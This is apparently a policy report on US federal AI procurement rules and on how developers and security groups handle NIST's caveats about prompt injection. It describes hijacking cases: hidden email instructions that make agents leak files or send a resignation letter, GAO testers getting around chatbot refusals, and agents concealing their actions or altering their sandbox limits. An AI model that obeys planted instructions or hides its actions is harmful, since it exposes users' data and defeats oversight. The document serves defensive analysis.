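In December 2025, OMB added a third memorandum, M-26-04, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles*, to carry out an executive order against ideological bias in language models. Although its subject is bias, it may do more than M-25-22 to give buyers figures on attacks. It requires agencies to ask language model vendors for an acceptable use policy, user resources, a way to report bad output, and model, system or data cards. OMB notes that these cards often include "identified risks and mitigations".

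Some developers' system cards now report how often prompt injection succeeds. A buyer who requests the cards to check for bias may also find a large difference in security, such as the tenfold one between Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. OMB allows agencies to use the disclosures more broadly when comparing offers, but only if the solicitation lists the relevant factors, so an agency that wants to favor the safer product must include security among them.

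The cards are limited as evidence because developers write them, choose most of the tests and can omit results. OMB acknowledges that if an agency buys through a reseller, the available information depends on the developer's willingness to cooperate. Hickok (2026), writing for the legal site Lawfare, criticized the memorandum for letting vendors evaluate themselves and for weak scrutiny of existing contracts. OMB mentions red teaming only as something agencies may ask about, and only in connection with bias.

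If a vendor refuses to correct a violation of the bias principles, the agency can end the contract. OMB also wants agencies to make the relevant terms a condition of payment. It sets no such consequence for a high attack success rate. M-26-04 expires in December 2027 unless OMB extends it.

### GSA's contract clause

GSA's clause binds vendors directly. The first draft, GSA's *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (March 2026), required contracting officers to insert it in contracts for AI. GSA (2026) published a revised draft in June and asked for comments before deciding whether to make a formal rule. It issued the final text on 28 September as a class deviation, an approved departure from its purchasing regulation for a whole category of contracts, and the clause took effect on 19 October. The clause remains policy until GSA withdraws it or turns it into a formal rule,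 according to FedScoop's *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*.

The clause mostly protects government data. Vendors may not train their models on that data without permission and must delete it when the contract ends. MeriTalk's *GSA’s New AI Contract Safeguards Take Effect* reports that vendors must report security incidents that may affect government data within 72 hours of discovering them, then send the government daily updates until the incidents are resolved. None of OMB's three memoranda requires vendors to report incidents.

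The duty GSA set covers more than ordinary computer break-ins. It appears to include a prompt injection that sends government files to a stranger, because that affects the files' confidentiality. But the 72 hours start only when the vendor discovers the incident, and the vendor may never notice it because a hijacked agent may conceal what it did.

A record of the agent's actions makes discovery more likely. MeriTalk reports that if a system works through intermediate steps, such as searching files or calling tools, the vendor must provide a summary of the recorded steps, including through an audit trail that the agency's software can read. The vendor does not have to explain the model's reasoning. The summary is useful if ordinary software writes it from a log of the agent's actions, because a hijacked model writing its own summary can leave out the step that would reveal the hijacking.

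GSA also requires vendors to provide "commercially reasonable means" for human oversight and to make "reasonable efforts" to ensure the model is accurate and objective. These are promises of effort, which a vendor can honestly make about a language model. MeriTalk's description of the duty to protect government data from unauthorized disclosure includes no similar qualification. If a contracting officer interprets that duty strictly, a vendor whose assistant follows one hidden instruction to disclose data may have broken the contract, however hard the vendor tried to prevent it. A vendor cannot safely rely on the model's training to meet that duty, so it would have to restrict what the assistant can send.

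The government can run automated assessments of the model for safety and other factors and suspend its use at any time, FedScoop reports. Under the June draft, it could suspend use only until the vendor had satisfactorily fixed performance problems. The change helps when the vendor may be unable to fix a weakness, because the government no longer has to resume use after a partial repair.

GSA may have dropped a requirement that would have passed on the caveats more directly. The March draft would have required vendors to disclose their systems' limitations and training methods, according to ExecutiveGov's *GSA Memo Sets Data Safeguarding Rules for Contractor LLMs* (2026), but MeriTalk's account of the final clause does not mention this requirement. Industry had criticized the draft's breadth, including its ban on foreign AI components, according to Mondaq's *GSA Issues Final Rule On Large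 Language Model Procurements* (2026).

The final clause also applies to fewer contracts. GSA limited it to purchases in which a language model is a "material feature" and government data goes directly into the model or comes out of it. Like OMB's M-25-22, the clause exempts products in which the model is incidental, but FedScoop reports that it expressly covers AI-enabled document and productivity tools. GSA's clause is therefore more likely than M-25-22 to cover an email program with a built-in assistant.

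Vendors remain responsible for models they did not build. They must use their best efforts to check subcontractors that handle government data. According to Legal 500, they can rely on attestations and existing authorizations such as those from FedRAMP, the federal program that approves cloud services largely on the basis of SP 800-53 controls. GSA generally requires vendors to keep government data on agreed premises or in FedRAMP-authorized services. An authorization is good evidence about matters such as encryption and access control, but weak evidence about prompt injection, because NIST has not finished the overlays that would adapt the SP 800-53 controls to AI.

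Vendors must also give preference to systems developed and run in the United States, and disclose any model changes made at a foreign government's request. These rules help protect data from foreign governments that might demand access to it. They are a poor substitute for testing resistance to attack, because Reflection AI's comparison showed that an American model can be easier to hijack than a Chinese one.

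### The defense authorization act

Congress has given the Pentagon the most explicit instructions on AI security. The annual defense law for fiscal 2026 includes a subtitle on AI in its cyberspace provisions, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026). Section 1512 gives the department 180 days to write a security policy that includes protections against AI-specific threats, according to GovWin IQ's *Which AI Provisions Made it into the Final FY 2026 NDAA?* AI Law Wiki's *NDAA FY2026 AI Provisions* lists data poisoning and jailbreaks among those threats. The wiki is weak authority for the wording of a statute, but if its list is right, Congress has named attacks that OMB leaves out.

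Section 1513 directs the department to develop a framework for the cybersecurity and physical security of the AI it acquires. In *CMMC for AI*, the lawyer Matthew Ferraro calls this "an important first". The paper's title refers to the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification, a program that requires many defense contractors to show that they meet security requirements written by NIST. If the AI framework works the same way, it could make parts of AI 100-2 binding on a large industry.

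Whether defense contracts reflect the caveats depends on the framework the Defense Department writes under Section 1513. The section applies mainly to the government, according to AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513*, an entry in a database of AI laws, and vendors will have duties only when the framework is written into their contracts. The department also has to weigh the costs of security requirements against their benefits, so Congress has left room for some remaining risk.

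For fiscal 2027, a subcommittee of the House Armed Services Committee proposed a Defense Department program for reporting AI incidents and vulnerabilities. Vulnerability reports would be especially useful to buyers, because a department could learn about a working attack before anyone used it. The proposal also included a framework for deploying AI models rapidly, which might leave less time to act on the reports.

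The four texts that apply to civilian agencies compare as follows.

| Question | M-25-21, using AI | M-25-22, buying AI | M-26-04, bias | GSA clause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cites AI 100-2 or AI 800-1? | No | No | No | None reported |
| Names attacks on models? | Evasion and manipulation | No | No | None reported |
| Requires adversarial testing? | No | No | No | None reported; government may run assessments |
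| Requires disclosure of weaknesses? | Encourages agencies to record limitations | Vendor's test procedures | Cards, which often list risks | Summary of steps; foreign modifications |
| Requires notice of incidents? | No | No | No, only a channel for complaints | Yes, within 72 hours of discovery |
| Treatment of remaining risk | An official signs for it | Regular evaluation | Not addressed | Mostly promises of effort; use can stop at any time |

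### Buying an assistant that reads outside email

Suppose a federal grants office uses a GSA contract to buy an AI assistant that reads applicants' emails, finds their applications and sends replies. The vendor built the product on another company's model. An applicant emails a question that contains an invisible instruction to attach a rival's budget to the reply.

The office first has to decide whether the assistant is high-impact. If it only answers questions about deadlines and missing forms, its output is probably not a principal basis for any decision about a grant. In that case M-25-21 does not require tests before use, an impact assessment or a signature. If the assistant also ranked applications, M-25-21 would probably require all three. The assistant is equally exposed to the hidden instruction in both cases, because the exposure comes from reading strangers' mail while having access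 to the files.

In the solicitation, the office has to request the documents listed in M-26-04. The vendor sends the model developer's system card, which gives an attack success rate for the model. The rate does not cover the vendor's product, which has its own tools and filters. Unless the office made resistance to attack a selection factor, it may not be able to use the rate to choose between offers.

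OMB then requires the office to test the offered products as far as practicable. The vendor shows that the assistant finds the right application and writes a polite, accurate reply, but neither side has to test it with a hidden instruction. The office also needs an authorization to operate, the security approval that federal information systems must have before deployment. The official who grants it can examine the assistant's permissions, and this is the best chance in the process to notice that a program reading strangers' email can also send out any applicant's file. Whether the official notices depends on his or her knowledge of prompt injection, since none of OMB's memoranda mentions it.

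Once the contract is signed, the GSA clause requires the vendor to protect the applications, keep an audit trail and report incidents. When the attack arrives, the assistant uses its own valid credentials to open the rival's budget and sends it through the approved mail system. None of this would set off an ordinary alarm, so the office may find out only when the rival complains. It then has to search the audit trail for the reply.

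Mondaq notes that GSA excluded metadata and logs from the model outputs that count as government data. The office may therefore have a weaker claim to the vendor's other records and have to rely on the audit trail. It can suspend the assistant immediately. FedScoop reports that if the office ends the contract for cause, the vendor's liability for decommissioning costs is limited to 25 percent of the affected order, which would be $500,000 on a $2 million order. FedScoop does not say who compensates the rival.

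The vendor has had to show that the assistant works, stores data in approved places and keeps records, but the office has had to work out for itself whether a stranger could take control of the assistant, how often that would happen and how much risk to accept.

Existing rules would let the office ask for more. M-25-22 encourages contracts based on measurable performance, so the office could require a red team that knows the product's defenses to attack it for a fixed number of hours, and set a maximum success rate for those attacks. The vendor would repeat the test before each major update. OMB warns agencies to check that such measures match the agency's goals. A limit on successful attacks from a fixed, public list would fail that check, because the vendor could train the model to resist those particular attacks.

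The office could also demand a guarantee, but only about the software around the model. Before a reply is sent, ordinary program code could check that every attached file belongs to the applicant receiving it, and block the message if any does not. The vendor can promise that the code will do this whatever the email says, and the office can inspect the code. This check would have stopped the assistant from attaching the rival's budget, but not from copying figures from the budget into the text of its reply. To prevent that, the vendor would also have to limit each conversation to the files of the applicant who started it. Even then, a hidden instruction could make the assistant state the wrong deadline, and for errors of that kind the office would still have only the red team's results to rely on.

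## How have AI developers and the security industry used the caveats?

The grants office's vendor would get its model from a developer such as OpenAI or Anthropic, and the security industry would supply much of its advice on protecting that model. Developers and security companies may have reached the same caveats as NIST on their own, because a company that attacks its own products learns how often the defenses fail. A statement that resembles NIST's is therefore weak evidence that NIST influenced it.

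### What developers admit about prompt injection

In October 2025 OpenAI launched ChatGPT Atlas, a web browser with an agent that can click and type for the user. Security researchers then showed that a few words hidden in a Google Doc could manipulate the agent (Fortune, 2025). In *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025), published that December, OpenAI admitted that prompt injection is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'". OpenAI compared the attack to scams against people, whereas Vassilev and colleagues cite mathematical results. But OpenAI also wrote that the nature of the attack makes "deterministic security guarantees challenging", which is close to NIST's point.

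OpenAI responded by training a language model to attack Atlas. The attacking model writes an injection and sends it to a simulator, which runs the Atlas agent and returns a record of the agent's reasoning and actions. The attacking model then revises the injection and tries again several times before choosing a final version. In OpenAI's example, the attacking model planted an email that told the agent to send a resignation letter to the user's chief executive. When the user later asked for an out-of-office reply, the agent read the email and sent the resignation letter.

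OpenAI then trains Atlas to resist the attacks that worked. This is adversarial training, so the agent's resistance depends on how strong the attacking model is. OpenAI's attacker can read the agent's private reasoning, which outsiders can't, and OpenAI reported that the attacker found strategies its human red team had not. Developers still need human testers, who did better than the automated search in tests by Nasr and colleagues.

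OpenAI also advised users to keep the agent logged out of websites where possible, to check each request for confirmation, and to avoid broad instructions such as telling it to read their email and do whatever is needed. The Decoder's *OpenAI admits prompt injection may never be fully solved* objected that comparing prompt injection to scams shifts responsibility to users, who can learn to recognize a scam but cannot repair an agent. The objection is right about hidden text, which users never see, but weaker against the advice on logins, because users know best which accounts a task needs.

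Anthropic made a similar admission when it released Claude Opus 4.5, on 24 November 2025 according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots*. It wrote that "no browser agent is immune to prompt injection" and that a 1 percent attack success rate is still a meaningful risk. It also reported that its browser extension's original safeguards lowered the success rate against Opus 4.5 only from 8.0 to 7.6 percent, while the newer ones lowered it to 1.4 percent.

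Anthropic had offered that first version only as a research preview, and it cited the improvement when it opened the extension to all Max subscribers. This staged release fits the advice on limited access in AI 800-1. Anthropic did not say what success rate would have led it to wait, so outsiders cannot check whether it followed a rule.

By 2026 Anthropic relied more on software around the model. It reported that no attacks succeeded against Opus 5 in 129 browser scenarios, but according to The Decoder, that result depends on a setting called Auto Mode, which scans incoming material for hidden instructions and separately blocks dangerous actions. Without Auto Mode, the attack success rate was 3.7 percent. Blocking actions separately helps because text that fools both the model and the scanner does not necessarily make a dangerous action look safe.

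On the fourfold test, OpenAI and Anthropic both state the limit and turn it into controls, but neither company's post mentions NIST, the source federal readers would expect.

### What developers say about misuse

Developers were more defensive when the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates for Congress, tested their chatbots for misuse. In spring 2026 its investigators covertly tested ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok, asking two for help with an invented bombing and two for help with an invented attack on the electrical grid. All four put up some resistance, such as refusals, but the investigators got usable information from each in less than 12 hours, according to MeriTalk's *GAO Finds 4 AI Platforms Helped Plan Attacks During Testing* (2026). GAO judged the resulting plans largely viable, though they also drew on outside sources and the investigators' own experience.

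IBTimes UK's *US Watchdog Got Four Popular AI Chatbots To Help Plan Terror Attacks* (2026) describes the companies' written responses. Anthropic questioned whether the chatbots had given the investigators any advantage over an ordinary internet search. NIST raises the same question in AI 800-1 under the term "marginal risk". GAO agreed that a controlled comparison would be useful but said it was outside the scope of the investigation. Anthropic's objection weakens the evidence about harm but not the evidence about safeguards, since the investigators got around the chatbots' initial refusals of some requests.

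OpenAI submitted the requests behind 325 of the responses to its newer model, GPT-6 Astra, which generally refused more often or gave safer answers. Nobody outside the company verified this. Investigators had written the requests for an older model, so the results do not show what they could do in another 12 hours against Astra. CAISI exposed the same weakness in its hijacking experiment. Google and SpaceXAI, which runs Grok, also pointed to improvements since the tests.

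The companies' monitoring was slow or hard to interpret. One company suspended an investigator's account only after the testing had ended, which would do little to stop a user who already had the plan. Two others removed parts of the chat histories, and GAO could not tell whether they had done so for safety or by mistake.

### OWASP, MITRE ATLAS and the Cloud Security Alliance

Companies that build products on other people's models often take advice from the Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a nonprofit that ranks the ten most serious risks of language model applications. In the 2025 edition, *LLM01:2025 Prompt Injection* includes a mild form of the caveat, stating that it is "unclear if there are fool-proof methods of prevention".

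*Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* (Coker, 2026) reports that the August 2026 edition of OWASP's list of LLM risks recommends that designers assume attackers will eventually get past the model's instructions, and then restrict what the model may do and where its output may go. OWASP called this the most effective approach, whereas Vassilev and colleagues said only that designers "may" proceed this way. OWASP also moved "excessive agency", which means giving a model more tools, permissions or independence than its job requires, from sixth place to third. The change draws attention to the part of the problem that designers can control.

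Prompt injection tops OWASP's list for the third time, but OWASP noted that it would not make the top ten if recorded incidents alone decided the ranking. OWASP attributes this to teams working hard to stop the attack, so that few successful cases reach public databases. That is plausible, but the count would also be low if victims didn't notice that their agents had been hijacked, or if criminals had easier methods. The incident data fit all three explanations, so the first-place ranking depends on practitioners' judgment and on tests such as the Gray Swan competitions.

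OWASP (2026) announced that its new list has more links to other frameworks, including NIST's. The linked NIST documents appear to be the Generative AI Profile and the AI Risk Management Framework, because Cyber Security News names those two and not AI 100-2. Its article is not fully reliable, since it ranks one risk tenth that Coker ranks sixth. If it is right about the links, a developer who follows them from OWASP's prompt injection entry will reach NIST documents that contain less about the limits of defenses than the entry itself.

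MITRE, a nonprofit that runs research centers for the US government, maintains ATLAS, a knowledge base of attacks on AI systems. ATLAS sorts attacks by the attacker's immediate aim and technique, and links them to documented cases. *Securing AI Systems* (Kiribuchi, Zenitani and Semitsu, 2025), a guide from Japan's AI Safety Institute, matches 11 types of attack to the entries in ATLAS and in NIST's taxonomy. The table gives the number of matching entries for some of these types.

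| Attack | NIST's taxonomy | MITRE ATLAS |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | 6 | 4 |
| Data poisoning | 5 | 5 |
| Evasion | 2 | 3 |
| Property inference (learning general facts about the training data) | 1 | None |
| Code injection | None | 2 |
| Adversarial fine-tuning (harmful retraining of a model) | None | None |

A security team that uses both has to translate between them, and some attacks have no counterpart. Kiribuchi and colleagues found NIST's taxonomy complex and repetitive, and replaced it with a simpler one sorted by technique. Their stated contributions cover attacks, impacts and attackers' capabilities but not how well defenses work, so the guide covers the part of AI 100-2 that is easiest to list. ATLAS documents cases in which an attack worked against somebody, which may persuade a skeptical manager more than a general statement that defenses are weak.

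The Cloud Security Alliance (CSA), an industry association, starts from OWASP's list instead of NIST's. In *The OWASP Top 10 for LLMs*, Rempe (2025) matched each of OWASP's risks to CSA's advice and recommended several layers of defense against prompt injection, beginning with stricter handling of inputs. Layers are sensible, but by themselves they don't address NIST's warning that defenses can fail together. The software company Red Hat made this objection more directly in *Beyond guardrails*, which calls current methods against prompt injection "insufficient". Red Hat asked why an attacker who can trick one model could not also trick the second model that checks it. It recommended research on limiting the damage, among other approaches.

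OWASP's guidance may also enter formal standards sooner than AI 100-2 does. A separate project, the OWASP AI Exchange, says it has contributed 70 pages to ISO/IEC 27090, an international standard on AI security, and 50 pages to standards for the European Union's AI Act. These page counts don't show how much of the material the committees will keep.

### Doubts about the recommended remedy

NIST, OWASP and Red Hat all advise designers to restrict what a compromised model can do. Ariel Fogel, a researcher at Pillar Security and an OWASP contributor, warned at a security conference in June that some restrictions fail too (Poireault, 2026, *Prompt Injection Remains Unsolved, OWASP Researcher Warns*). He said that sandboxes (isolated environments) and allow-lists (lists of commands that an agent may run without asking) worked for human operators but can fail with agents. In some attacks, the allow-list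 helped attackers because it already included the commands they needed. In others, the agent's own output changed the boundaries of its sandbox.

These failures add two conditions to NIST's advice without refuting it. The agent must not be able to change its own limits, and the designer must consider what an attacker could do by combining permitted actions.

Fogel also discussed a rule for deciding which agents need tighter limits. The developer Simon Willison had identified a "lethal trifecta" of access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and the ability to communicate with the outside world. Under what Fogel called Meta's "rule of two", an agent may have at most two of these properties in a session unless a person approves its actions. The benefits agency's assistant had all three because it read strangers' letters, opened claimants' files and sent replies. The rule would have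 required the agency to remove one of the three or have a person approve the assistant's actions.

Fogel called the rule helpful for limiting damage but not a complete defense, because researchers have shown attacks that need only two of the properties. For example, an assistant that reads letters and edits files but cannot send anything could still follow an instruction hidden in a letter to change the writer's benefit. The rule protects against leaks better than against false or damaging changes.

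### How the press and vendors reported each edition

SecurityWeek's report on NIST, headlined "No Silver Bullet Against Adversarial Machine Learning Attacks", quoted a January 2024 remark by NIST's Apostol Vassilev about "snake oil" and included NIST's statement that no foolproof protection exists. However, it swapped the definitions of predictive and generative AI. Readers would have learned that defenses are weak, but not which defenses or for which kind of system.

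NIST's announcement in March 2025 contained no such warning, and the coverage varied more. Infosecurity Magazine's *NIST Warns of Significant Limitations in AI/ML Security Mitigations* put the limits in its headline and explained the trade-off with accuracy, the difficulty of detection and the lack of reliable benchmarks, which was a more exact account than the "snake oil" remark. Caine's *NIST Releases Final Report on AI/ML Cybersecurity Threats and Mitigations*, written for a homeland security audience, mentioned in half a sentence that the document discusses limitations but did not say what they are.

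In SecurityWeek's report, Joseph Thacker of the security company AppOmni praised the 2024 edition as the best AI security publication he had seen and said it was clear about the problem "not being a solved problem yet". Troy Batterberry, who runs EchoMark, a company that hides tracking marks in documents, said there was no "one-size-fits-all solution" but that preparedness was critical. Both repeated the caveat, and their companies gained some publicity from NIST's name.

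Adversa AI's *NIST's New AML Taxonomy* is a clearer case of citing the document without the caveat. Adversa AI, which sells red teaming, published this summary of the 2025 edition a week after the release. The summary recommended that companies update their risk assessments and test realistic scenarios, and it credited NIST with describing successful strategies for managing AI risks. It omitted NIST's statement that defenses are limited and its warning that tests may underestimate attackers. The second omission matters more, because red teaming customers need to know that the danger may be greater than a clean result suggests.

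Adversa AI also overstated how much was new in NIST's 2025 edition, which gives customers a reason to buy another test. It presented indirect prompt injection as a newly addressed threat, but Thacker had praised the 2024 edition for its examples of that attack.

Similar omissions followed NIST's draft Cyber AI Profile, in which Megas and colleagues warned that a model can always leak data it can access. SiliconANGLE's *NIST releases draft AI cybersecurity framework profile to guide secure AI adoption* (2025) did not mention the warning, but it quoted Melissa Ruzzi of AppOmni, who raised a version of the caveat as a criticism of NIST. She objected that the draft lacked guidance for systems in which one AI directs another, and said such systems can't be controlled as deterministically as some of the guidance suggests.

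A vendor could sell a product as "aligned with" AI 100-2, but the phrase would mean little because the document sets no requirements for products. The vendor could honestly claim to test for particular attacks in NIST's index. A buyer should then ask which ones, and whether the testers adapted their attacks to the buyer's own defenses.

### Influence and agreement

The best evidence that NIST changed anyone's work is in vocabulary and tests. Kiribuchi and colleagues wrote that the sources NIST cited played "a substantial role" in their analysis. Thacker planned to use NIST's glossary so that he and his language models would share the same definitions. According to CyberSaint's *What is the OWASP Top 10 for LLM and Agentic AI*, NIST was also represented on the review board of OWASP's separate list of risks for AI agents, published in December 2025. NIST could have influenced the list through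 the board, but its membership doesn't show what it contributed.

The government's testers have affected developers more directly. CAISI helped build the Gray Swan test that Anthropic uses in its system cards, so government work shaped the figures a leading developer uses to judge its defenses. This supports the view that NIST changed practice, but CAISI's influence came through writing and running attacks, and Anthropic could have worked on the test without reading AI 100-2.

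OWASP's stronger advice in 2026 also fits the view that the caveats had an effect. More than a year earlier, NIST had advised designers to assume that a model will produce malicious output. But by 2026 other people had given similar advice, and some of them had closer connections to the companies concerned. In August 2025 researchers at Brave, which makes a rival browser, found an indirect prompt injection vulnerability in Comet, Perplexity's AI browser. *Prompt injections in agentic browsers*, a page by one of the researchers, claims that OpenAI adopted several of the team's recommendations when it released Atlas. The researcher has an interest in the claim, but it is easier to check than a general claim that NIST had influence, because it names a product and specific advice.

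Agreement can also arise because NIST drew its caveats mostly from published experiments that developers read too. For example, Google's *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) cites early papers on adversarial examples and a study of the limits of defenses that alter inputs at random. Security companies also helped write the caveats, so some of the agreement between NIST and industry is industry agreeing with its own researchers. A researcher from Robust Intelligence, an AI security company, co-wrote the 2024 edition, and two Cisco employees co-wrote the 2025 edition.

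Citing NIST can still help a security vendor, because customers may suspect the vendor of exaggerating an attack to sell a defense, and a government scientist has less reason to exaggerate. Thacker, Batterberry and Adversa AI could all gain credibility this way, but only Adversa AI left out the warning that would have made its own service look less complete. Whether a company includes such warnings is a better test of how it uses NIST than whether it cites NIST at all.

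### Practitioners without evidence of their own

NIST's caveats should matter most to people who cannot run an automated attacker or hire hundreds of red teamers. Small studies suggest that many of them know little about attacks on machine learning. *Comparative Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia* (Kakkad, Chung and colleagues, 2026) summarizes several. In interviews with 28 organizations, Kumar and colleagues found that most machine learning engineers and incident responders lacked the skills to secure their systems. Boenisch and colleagues found low awareness among 72 participants, who put functionality before security. Mink and colleagues interviewed 21 people and identified little exposure to the subject and its tools as a main obstacle.

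Kakkad and colleagues ran their own survey of 12 professionals. Concern about the attacks was associated with education and work experience in security, but not in machine learning. The evidence for this contrast is weak. The *p*-values, which measure how easily chance could produce such a result, were 0.017 and 0.035 for security and 0.101 and 0.056 for machine learning. A standard correction for running six such tests would require a value below about 0.008, and only one result, for a background in privacy, would meet that threshold.

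Seven of the 12 practitioners Kakkad and colleagues surveyed said they kept up with security developments, most often through X and LinkedIn. Others mentioned blogs, courses and news sites, and one read research papers. NIST is not among the sources listed. The researchers recruited some participants at a 2023 conference, before NIST had finished the first full edition of AI 100-2, so the survey cannot show that practitioners ignored it. It does suggest that they were more likely to see the caveats in a post or headline than in the document, so a vendor's summary that omits them does more harm.

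About two thirds of the participants expected security measures to affect a model's accuracy more than its speed or overall performance. Reduced accuracy is also the main drawback that Vassilev and colleagues attribute to the leading defenses. The participants may not know how little protection a company can get in exchange for the lost accuracy.

Researchers can miss the caveats too. Kakkad and colleagues write that adversarial training, filters that detect adversarial examples and a method called feature squeezing are all "proven effective". Vassilev and colleagues are far more cautious about both detectors and adversarial training. The claim is one sentence in a background section, but the 2026 paper it appears in is about teaching people to understand adversarial attacks.
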